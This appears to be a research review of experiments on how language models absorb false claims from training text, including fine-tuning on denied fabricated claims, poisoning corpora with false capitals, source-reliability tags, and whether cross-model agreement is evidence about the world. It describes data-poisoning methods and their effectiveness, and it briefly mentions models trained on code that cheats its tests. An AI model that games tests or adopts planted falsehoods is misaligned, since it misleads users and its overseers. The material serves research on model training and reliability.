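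Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) examined the effect in detail in *Negation Neglect*. Their six invented claims include that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python, that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, and that a man called Brennan Holloway, who doesn't exist, is a dentist. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treat it as true, using a variant of synthetic-document fine-tuning. They then placed denials in three ways:

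- around the document, with several sentences before and after it stating that the contents are fabricated and that nobody should believe them;
- around each sentence, with a further denial immediately before and after every sentence that refers to the claim;
- inside the claim, in newly written documents that treat it as a myth and contain sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold".

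The main model was a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each claim and asked it 50 questions of four types, some meant to detect models that only repeat the words. The belief rate, the share of answers that treat the claim as true, averaged 2.5% before fine-tuning and 92.4% after training on documents without denials. With denials around the documents, it was 88.6%, so they removed only about 4% of the increase. Putting denials around each sentence gave a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model also learned claims from documents that denied them.

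The models could understand the denials. When the researchers put the same labelled documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the belief rate was 15.3%, nearly the opposite of the result from training.

Denials inside the claim itself worked much better. The belief rate was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other, that Brennan Holloway is a dentist. When asked open questions, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him. Mayne and colleagues suspected that sentences such as "Brennan Holloway is not a dentist" had linked the name with the profession. When they repeated the training with words related to dentistry left out of the prediction error, the rate fell to 1.6%.

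The position of the denial may matter because training adjusts the model's parameters to make the sentences in a document more probable. Between its opening and closing warnings, a labelled document contains the same sentences as one that asserts the claim. If the denial is part of the sentence, training makes a true sentence more probable.

Mayne and colleagues extended the denials to state what really happened, for example that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race. This helped only partly, as the belief rate was still 39.9%, and it was highest for the more plausible claims. They also replaced the denials with four other kinds of qualification, such as stating that the claim is fiction or that it has a 3% probability of being true. The smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% with every kind, whether the qualifications surrounded the documents or the sentences.

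### An explanation and a repetition

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to favor one kind of solution when several fit the data. A model that trains on the labelled Vesuvius documents could learn that the volcano erupted in 2015, or that a set of fabricated documents claims it did. Either would help it predict the text.

In one experiment, the smaller Qwen model was trained on documents with denials around each sentence and, at the same time, on the original model's own answers to 150 questions about the claim. Those answers either denied the claim or left it out. The trained model continued to deny the claim, and its prediction error on documents labelled this way that it had not trained on fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the extra answers. The model can therefore fit the documents just as well while treating the claim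 as false.

Mayne and colleagues then removed the extra answers and continued training on the documents alone. The belief rate rose quickly, as we would expect if ordinary training favors the solution in which the model believes the claims. But the extra answers may have taught the model only a shallow habit of denying the claims in conversation, which any further training would have weakened. Continuing the training on unrelated text instead would distinguish these explanations. Mayne and colleagues also leave open where the bias comes from.

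Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated part of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. He used the original documents about Sheeran and Holloway and wrote new ones about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. He also tried to overcome the effect with "Goggles", small networks that change the updates a model receives during training. He trained the Goggles so that a model trained on unlabelled documents would answer as if it had been told they were fictional. The Goggles are not used after training. The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted content as false.

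| Training | Sheeran | Holloway | Invented novelists | Other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with labels | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without labels, with Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The labels made no consistent difference. The 30% for Holloway is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence that the labels made matters worse. The invented people are a useful test because the original model knows nothing about them. The trained model's only information about Holloway came from documents that repeatedly state his story is untrue, yet it presented him as real.

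Like the experiment on Vesuvius, the results with Goggles show that a model can store a document's content together with its status as fiction. The status held over 656 training steps, but the Goggles were in use throughout. Penman trained only a small set of added parameters in a single 8-billion-parameter model, so his results don't show what would happen if all the parameters could change.

In an early online comment, Ivanov pointed out that repeated denials had a weaker effect with fewer training steps, and he expected later reproductions to find smaller effects. Penman's reproduction found effects that were no smaller for the labels he tested. Someone else reported online that attributing the documents to a known fiction writer, or quoting an expert who rejected the claim, reduced belief much more than a denial alone. That experiment used a single claim, and the person who ran it later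 agreed that the difference came largely from the wording of the labels.

### Learning which sources to trust

Other experiments show that models can learn to give some text more weight than other text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used invented markers of reliability that had no meaning of their own, so models could learn to trust them only from the training data.

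They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random aliases. Cleopatra, for example, might become "xyz". A definition is a short text consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, and it links "xyz" to Cleopatra. The tags are two random strings of six characters, one acting as a reliable source and the other as an unreliable one. The experiment has two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions with the reliable tag and never fitted those with the unreliable tag.
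2. They continued fine-tuning on definitions of new aliases, without any questions and answers. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a new tag that the model had never seen.

When then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag than if it had carried the unreliable one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random choices. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for distinguishing the tags, and it predicted both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage must therefore have changed how much the model learned from each kind.

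The size of the difference depended on how well the tag had predicted reliability. When the tag was uninformative, the model treated both tags alike. When the reliable tag had been right for 95% of the people, the model followed it even for the other 5%, where the training answers contradicted it. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

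The model learned something from the statements with the unreliable tag, which were always wrong. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with misleading definitions than on aliases with none. When asked directly whom a new alias stood for, the model did better if the definition carried the new tag than if it carried the reliable one, a result that is unexplained. When the two stages were combined into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected.

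Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model stores the tag and uses it when answering. A classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell which tag had come with an alias. This suggests that the tag mainly affects how the model learns a definition, and that the model doesn't store where the definition came from. Their preferred explanation is that the first stage moves the parameters to a point where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves the answers that follow from it. They found some evidence for this, but don't consider it conclusive.

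In a smaller experiment, they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. Models trained on "is" definitions were better than models trained on "is not" definitions at naming the person behind an alias, but no better at answering questions about that person's life, such as which country he or she lived in. Denials inside the claim worked less well here than in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, though the definitions were only a few words long and the model was much smaller.

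In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on contradictory descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For each chatbot, a source called TechNews described one task and a source called BusinessNews described another. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included examples of the chatbot's task without naming a source, and the researchers set how often these agreed with TechNews. They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

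| Share of examples agreeing with TechNews | Answers matching TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Even when TechNews was right only 75% of the time, the model gave its version almost every time instead of dividing its answers three to one. This is close to what Li, Cao and colleagues found with groups of invented newspapers, so the result is less likely to depend on the details of one experiment. But in this test, Berglund and colleagues only asked the model to recall the chatbot's task. When they tried to make it act according to the more reliable source, the results were inconclusive.

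### Whether the findings conflict

In one set of experiments, models learned to discount an unreliable source, and in the other, they ignored a plain statement that a document was false. These results can both be true because training rewarded different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included questions and answers that a model could predict better if it trusted one tag and not the other. The labelled documents about Sheeran come with no other text that a model would predict worse if it learned that he won, so it would have to act on the meaning of the warning without that pressure.

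The two studies also measured different outcomes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared definitions from two sources and found that the model learned more from one, but not that it learned nothing from the other. Mayne and colleagues measured how often a model gives the false version. A model could learn somewhat less from a labelled document and still give the false version almost every time after training on 10,000 such documents.

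It also matters whether the documents offer a competing claim. GPT-3 had to choose between TechNews and BusinessNews, while the labelled documents in the main *Negation Neglect* experiment name no other winner of the race. Adding Lyles as the winner lowered the belief rate by about half. In an unpublished run that a member of the team described from memory, half of the documents supported the claim and half denied it within the sentence itself. The final belief rate in that run was near zero for the more egregious claims.

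If the difference is only that models haven't had a chance to learn what such labels mean, then training them on many labelled claims, along with other text that treats the same claims as false, should teach them to respect labels on new claims. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this and got mixed or negative results. They conclude that any learned sense of reliability either doesn't extend to explicit labels of this kind or is weaker than earlier work suggests. Penman similarly reads the evidence as showing that ordinary fine-tuning fails to connect an explicit label with an ability the model has.

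An informal 2026 post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, raises another apparent conflict by asking why a sentence in front of the training text usually keeps a model from learning unwanted behavior but usually fails to keep it from learning false claims. Inoculation prompting is a method for training on data that contains unwanted behavior, such as code that passes its tests by cheating. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behavior, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In tests reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, models trained this way learned to solve coding problems without learning to cheat the tests, while irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect.

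Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations that repeated a false claim, with an instruction that described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model gave the true version, even for plausible claims. A disclaimer alone, in the same kind of conversation, had no effect on plausible claims, so the protection came from asking the model to make the false statement.

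A likely reason is that the instruction already makes the false text probable, so training has little left to adjust. In a short additional experiment that fits this explanation, Mayne's team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, left that paragraph out of the prediction error, and trained the model to reply with a whole synthetic document. The model did not adopt the claim. However, the longer disclaimer that Slocum and colleagues placed on documents also summarized the false description, and it did not stop the model from adopting the claim. The model may have learned the claim from that summary, if the training program counted errors on it.

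Another possible answer is that the two methods measure different things. Studies of inoculation prompting often test whether bad behavior spreads to other situations, while *Negation Neglect* mostly tests whether models believe the claim in the documents. Mayne and colleagues also fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, with a warning not to respond this way. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model picked up the misbehavior, most strongly on questions close to the training conversations, but some other models did not.

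### Whether pretraining works the same way

The experiments on denials all fine-tune a model that has already learned what the world is like, using thousands of documents about one claim. In pretraining, a labelled page is one of billions, and other pages usually give the true version.

An obvious objection to extending the result to pretraining is that models recognize Sherlock Holmes as fictional. To choose test cases for another experiment, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) scored how real a finished model judged each of a list of real, fictional and newly invented entities to be. It kept the 146 that the model classified correctly and excluded five, four of them invented. So the ordinary combination of pretraining and later training teaches models to recognize most fiction.

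Models learn that Sherlock Holmes is fictional, which doesn't contradict *Negation Neglect*. Many pages call him "the fictional detective" or name the writer who created him. These pages put the denial inside the claim, and models learn such denials well. A novel that never states that it is fiction is closer to a labelled document with the label missing. We can't tell from a finished model which kind of page it learned Holmes is fictional from, or whether it learned this from fine-tuning after pretraining.

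Some evidence suggests that certain models handle negated statements poorly after pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models from six families, before and after fine-tuning, on negated statements about which country a city is in. Some pretrained models judged these statements correctly, but those from the OLMo 2 and Apertus families answered "False" almost every time. In the activations of these two models, the pattern that separates true from false simple statements reflected whether the city is in the country, regardless of the word "not". Fine-tuning on examples of good answers corrected their answers. The tests measured how models judge negated statements rather than what they learn from them, but a pretrained model that represents "Paris is not in France" much like "Paris is in France" might also learn similar things from both.

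Evidence from pretraining about source reliability is limited. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model with about 19 million parameters from scratch on a toy task in which aliases stood for numbers. It also learned more from definitions tagged as reliable, but the effect was weak. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports pretraining experiments in which seven-eighths of the text was junk. When the junk resembled real facts, models stored much less of the useful knowledge unless they trained for much longer. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, greatly reduced the problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" text in these experiments repeats facts about the same subjects, but does not necessarily agree with other text. A model could therefore learn to favor a site that repeats the same falsehoods.

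Retracted papers come close to a natural experiment. A journal usually leaves the text of the paper online and adds a notice at the top, much like the labels in the fine-tuning studies. In rough, unpublished checks, Mayne's team found cases in which a model gave a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the topic, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper. The corpus may also have contained copies from before the retraction, or articles that reported the finding as true. Because the full Olmo 3 corpus is public, researchers could count these copies and look for papers that appear only with the notice attached.

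## From one model following its data to many models agreeing

Most of the experiments so far edit the text of one model and then question that model. But the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured is between hundreds of models. To get from the experiments to the agreement takes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained on altered text gives the altered answer.
2. Different models trained on the same altered text do so alike.
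3. Planted facts behave like the facts on which models agree in practice.
4. Fine-tuning, where most of these experiments change the text, works like pretraining.
5. So when independently built models agree, their agreement is evidence about the text they share before it is evidence about the world.

The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, but these experiments would then not be a reason to believe it.

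### One model and one altered fact

A model usually gives the altered answer when the claim is plausible, the copies are numerous and the question is direct, but the altered answer's lead can be slim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu added false statements about countries' capitals to the training data. Their two smallest models also trained on 465 true statements about each country. With 500 false statements per country, these models ranked the false capital above the true one in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, they did so in every case.

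A companion set of runs measured the preference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two capitals are equally probable. With 1,000 false statements, the average was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger. A model can therefore score 100% on direct questions with only a small preference on each one, as Krestnikov found with pair accuracy.

A small lead may not carry over to other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu asked three of their models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, for the currency or continent of various countries' capitals. The models gave the false city's currency or continent in 63 of 231 answers when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they had to give just the answer. One model named Berlin as Chile's capital and the euro as its currency, but answered "Chilean peso" when it did not have to name the city.

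The altered text can also affect the guessing game when it doesn't change the answer to a direct question. With 500 false statements, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet these 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the guessing game moved from the true capital to the false one.

Most measurements of agreement use direct questions, often multiple-choice ones, so the premise holds best for questions of that kind.

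### Different models and the same altered fact

Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models from four companies with 1,000 false statements per capital. The table shows each model's results, in percent, on direct questions and in the guessing game with city cards, averaged over five training runs. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the control, which trained on the true capitals.

| Model | Chose false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in the game | True capital picked in the game |
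|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
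| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

Tian and Rizoiu didn't measure agreement between the models, but scores this close to 100% imply it. If two models trained on the same false capitals, the share of questions on which both choose the false capital is at least the sum of their scores minus 100%. Even for the two lowest scores in the table, 95.8% and 96.4%, that minimum is 92.2%.

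The game gives the opposite result. On the same boards, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 would both reach the true capital at least 50.1% of the time (88.4 + 61.7 − 100) and both reach the false one at most 2.8% of the time. They would agree on Berlin when asked for the capital of France, but mostly on Paris when they have to use the answer in the game.

The wording of a question can also make two models look alike or different. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were trained on 128 statements for each of 12 false capitals, and both then ranked all 12 false capitals above the true ones. When asked to name the city, Gemma replied with just the false city 11 times out of 12, and Llama did so once. Including replies that gave the false capital in a full sentence raised the totals to 12 for Gemma and 6 for Llama. When asked for a sentence about the capital, both models gave the false one 11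 times. Each model had only one training run, but the gap between them clearly depends on the prompt and the scoring rule.

Nobody seems to have tested this premise directly by planting facts in a corpus, separately pretraining several language models on it, and counting how often they give the same answer. The evidence consists of side-by-side comparisons of models, such as the table above and Mayne and colleagues' study of Qwen, Kimi and GPT models.

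The closest test with separately pretrained models concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 corpora, with three runs per corpus. They measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.811 between two runs on the same corpus and at 0.779 between runs on different corpora, so sharing a corpus made little difference to which requests a model refused.

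The corpus mattered more for the overall refusal rate, accounting for 49% of the variation between models. However, some of the 25 corpora may overlap heavily, since they differ partly in how their makers filtered and mixed the text. Refusals also depend on safety training, while a question about a planted capital has one answer that the text states outright. The result is still a warning that models can follow a corpus equally often without doing so on the same questions.

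Models that share all their pretraining text can also differ in what they predict. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters that had trained on the same data from different random starting points. For a given context, they measured the divergence between two models' predictions p and q as

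KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token s. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they separate.

Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the models became less alike, even though each was getting better at predicting text. The larger ones then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. Predictions differed least for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and most for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives, a group that includes city names. But two models can rank the same city first even if they assign different probabilities, and the trend with size suggests that much larger models would differ less.

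*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) varied whether models shared training data and measured how often they failed on the same people, though it used simple classifiers. The researchers trained two or three classifiers on credit and census records, each predicting something different about the same people. The classifiers trained either on the same records or on separate random samples from the same source. Sharing records generally made all of them fail on the same person more often, relative to what their individual error rates would predict. The individual error rates hardly changed. There were exceptions, and the difference between the two setups shrank as the samples grew.

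*Model Spec Midtraining* raises another difficulty, since the same text can teach different things to models with different training histories. Li, Wichers and colleagues started with two copies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that had not been fine-tuned. They trained one copy on documents that attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same taste to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed that taste, for example by preferring cream cheese to Brie.

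On subjects the conversations did not cover, such as art and transport, the first copy consistently preferred cheaper items. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The researchers repeated this with four random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less, so the shared conversations did contribute, but their effect depended on what the model had learned before.

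The conversations fitted both sets of values equally well, so only the earlier documents could make one set more likely than the other. A sentence that names Ballarat as the capital of Australia is much less ambiguous, so the experiment is a stronger objection for attitudes and interpretations than for names and dates.

### Planted facts and the errors models share

In the game experiments with the two smallest models, false statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at 500 statements per country and 35% at 1,000. No misconception makes up that much of the web. Models trained on this much false text could agree because of the amount alone.

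The bushfire experiment is closer to ordinary conditions because it used real Facebook posts, and the 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests, only 7 gave the posts' figure of 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu then wrote passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. For each version, they did three training runs and collected 12 answers in total.

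| Passages said | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged over deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

A model can learn the number without the arrests and the arrests without the number. But the experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show that several models would agree on either part. (The paper's main text names this model as Qwen3.5 and its appendix as the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.)

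Models also share many errors about things that aren't written on any page. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini assign probabilities to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as possible causes. Some answers may have leaked into the training text, but for the rest the models could only make similar guesses from similar background information. Planting a statement in a corpus tests whether a model repeats it, which is a different process from guessing.

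Models can also appear to share an error because the test's official answer is wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models answered D to a question whose official answer was B. Either they share a misconception or the official answer is wrong, in which case their agreement is good evidence about the world. The study found only 12 questions with shared wrong answers, too few to establish that the overlap exceeded chance. In the larger study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, an audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as having a possibly wrong official answer, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

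Planted facts are therefore a good model of shared errors about arbitrary details that a person could learn only by being told, such as a singer's birthplace, but a poor model of shared errors in estimates, forecasts and reasoning.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide the clearest evidence that what a model learns from fine-tuning depends on what it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 sample metaphors, then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, which none of the samples covered. The model still kept using one comparison for most of these subjects, such as time as a river, and it must have learned these comparisons in pretraining.

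They then added one metaphor for each subject to the training data. When that metaphor was already the model's most common, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers after training, compared with 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model adopted none of the food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times was enough to teach it.

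In other tests by Fortier and colleagues, a model's answers to the same open-ended question were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages increased the similarity only slightly. They concluded that the similarity originates in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly brings it out. They compared answers from the same model, so this is only indirect evidence about agreement between models. But if agreement between models also originates in pretraining, most experiments that plant facts change the training text at the wrong stage.

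One reply is that continued training on plain documents uses the same procedure as pretraining, since both adjust the parameters to predict the next token. The studies of invented facts also found that models learn from planted text during pretraining. But an invented fact doesn't have to replace an established answer. Of the experiments described so far, Krestnikov's come closest to replacing true statements throughout pretraining, but they used much smaller models than any company sells.

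The two stages also differ in how much further training a planted fact has to last through. After planting the false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model for 2,048 more steps on true statements about other countries. Its answers began with a false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 after it. But the extra training covered only about two million tokens, too few to show that the learning was permanent. In Hubble, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining had no detectable effect by the end, tens of billions of tokens later. A fine-tuning experiment can therefore overstate how many planted claims would remain in a finished model.

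### What agreement is evidence of

Even if all four premises are true, it remains to work out how much agreement should count as evidence for a claim. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how shared text limits it. Suppose that a corpus favors a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A model gives the version that its corpus favors with probability 0.9 and the other version with probability 0.1. If n models share a corpus but otherwise err independently, the strength of their agreement as evidence for the claim is

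L = [0.8 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 · 0.1ⁿ] / [0.2 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 · 0.1ⁿ].

L is how many times more likely the models are to agree on the claim if it is true than if it is false. If each model has its own corpus, and each corpus is right or wrong independently of the others, then each additional model that agrees multiplies L by the strength of one model's answer.

| Models that all make the claim | One shared corpus | Separate, independent corpora |
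|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | about 35,000 |

When models share a corpus, L can never exceed 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, however many of them agree, because the corpus itself is only that reliable. Their agreement is much stronger evidence about what the corpus favors than about whether the claim is true. Two models are 81 times as likely to agree on the claim if their corpus favors it as they are if it doesn't (0.9² / 0.1²).

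Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a similar effect in practice. Because their models' errors were correlated, averaging 30 answers from different models was only about as good as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Adding more models therefore helps little, whatever causes the correlation.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* attributes shared errors to shared text, arguing that a quirk of one model's design or training would have produced different patterns in different models. This rules out causes peculiar to one model, but all four models could share errors for other reasons, such as questions that mislead any reader or similar training on human feedback.

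*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a result that points against shared training text as the cause of agreement. Models and human readers each selected a fifth of the sentences in a document, and pairs of models overlapped more than pairs of readers did, after a correction for the sentences' position and length. Pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country (0.095 compared with 0.090). We might expect the opposite if shared text were the reason. However, a company's country is a poor guide to its training text, because companies everywhere draw on Common Crawl. Selecting sentences also depends more on judgment than on facts.

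Models may agree even without training on the same pages. Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, asked how much a model's output would change if someone collected a second corpus from the same source. For simple predictors based on word counts, quadrupling the size of both corpora reduced disagreement by only 5% to 40%. Disagreement between small neural networks fell much faster. If this continues at larger scales, models from two companies that sample the web separately could give much the same answers even if their training data had no pages in common. Their agreement would then be evidence about what people write on the web, and comparing the companies' lists of pages would not show why the models agree.

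Models can also agree on direct questions despite different training. Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about some capitals with false ones, then corrected the models by training them on the true statements again. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, much like models that had never trained on the false statements. But in the game they found the true capital only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance, while models given the same correction without the false training found it 88.4% of the time. This result comes from three runs of one small model. When the true statements stayed in the training text alongside the false ones, correction lowered the models' accuracy in the game only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

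*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports similar structure in the representations of vision and language models, which have little training data in common. The researchers take this as evidence that shared data doesn't fully explain the similarity. But they acknowledge that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo draw on overlapping corpora, and that separating shared data from shared structure in the world "remains an open question".

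### Two readings of resistance

The calculation assumes that a model knows only what its corpus favors. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues seem to contradict this, because the most egregious claims, such as a false law of gravity, failed to take hold. If the world can keep a model's answer from changing even when its training text favors a different one, agreement between models is better evidence about the world than the calculation suggests.

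One possible explanation is that the model understands how the world works. It has learned how objects fall and planets move, and it rejects the false law because the law is wrong. The other is that the false law conflicts with the rest of the model's training text, such as physics textbooks and accounts of space flights, and the model favors whatever fits most of that text, whether or not it is true.

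Changing a single fact can't show which reading is right. The new documents alter the law of gravity but leave the textbooks and accounts of space flights unchanged, and these describe the real world fairly accurately. A false claim therefore also conflicts with the remaining text, so the model should resist it on either reading. To separate the two readings, an experimenter has to vary whether a claim is true independently of whether it fits the text.

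| Change to the training text | If the model grasps the world | If the model favors what fits its text | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact, with its consequences left true | Resistance | Resistance | Resistance to egregious claims (Slocum and colleagues) |
| A false fact and all its consequences | Resistance | No resistance | Little or no resistance in small models trained on mathematics (Krestnikov) |
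| An odd statement that is neither true nor false | No resistance | Resistance | Resistance to a single example (Fortier and colleagues) |

The last two rows favor the second reading, but the evidence is thin. Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems, with no other text that could contradict the false rule. In the metaphor experiment, a few repetitions overcame the resistance. A preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues also found that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining corpus doesn't by itself predict which one a model prefers, so fitting the text must involve more than matching the most common phrase.

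Someone who favors the first reading can reply that a language model learns about the world only through text. Its grasp of gravity would then be a summary of what many documents imply, and nobody should expect it to stay correct if all of those documents were false. On this view, the question is whether the model works out an answer from varied evidence or repeats the most frequent statement. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number of direct false statements constant and removing the indirect evidence for the truth in stages, for example first the accounts of space flights and then those of tides. If the model's resistance to the false statements weakened at each stage, it would be using that evidence.

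Such a result would change the calculation but not invalidate it. A claim is less likely to be wrong when people writing for different purposes support it in many ways than when many pages copy the same sentence from one another. If the corpus favored a claim with probability 0.99 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false, the limit on L would rise from 4 to 99. Agreement between models would then be strong evidence for the law of gravity, but still weak evidence for a minor singer's birthplace if every page had copied it from the same source.
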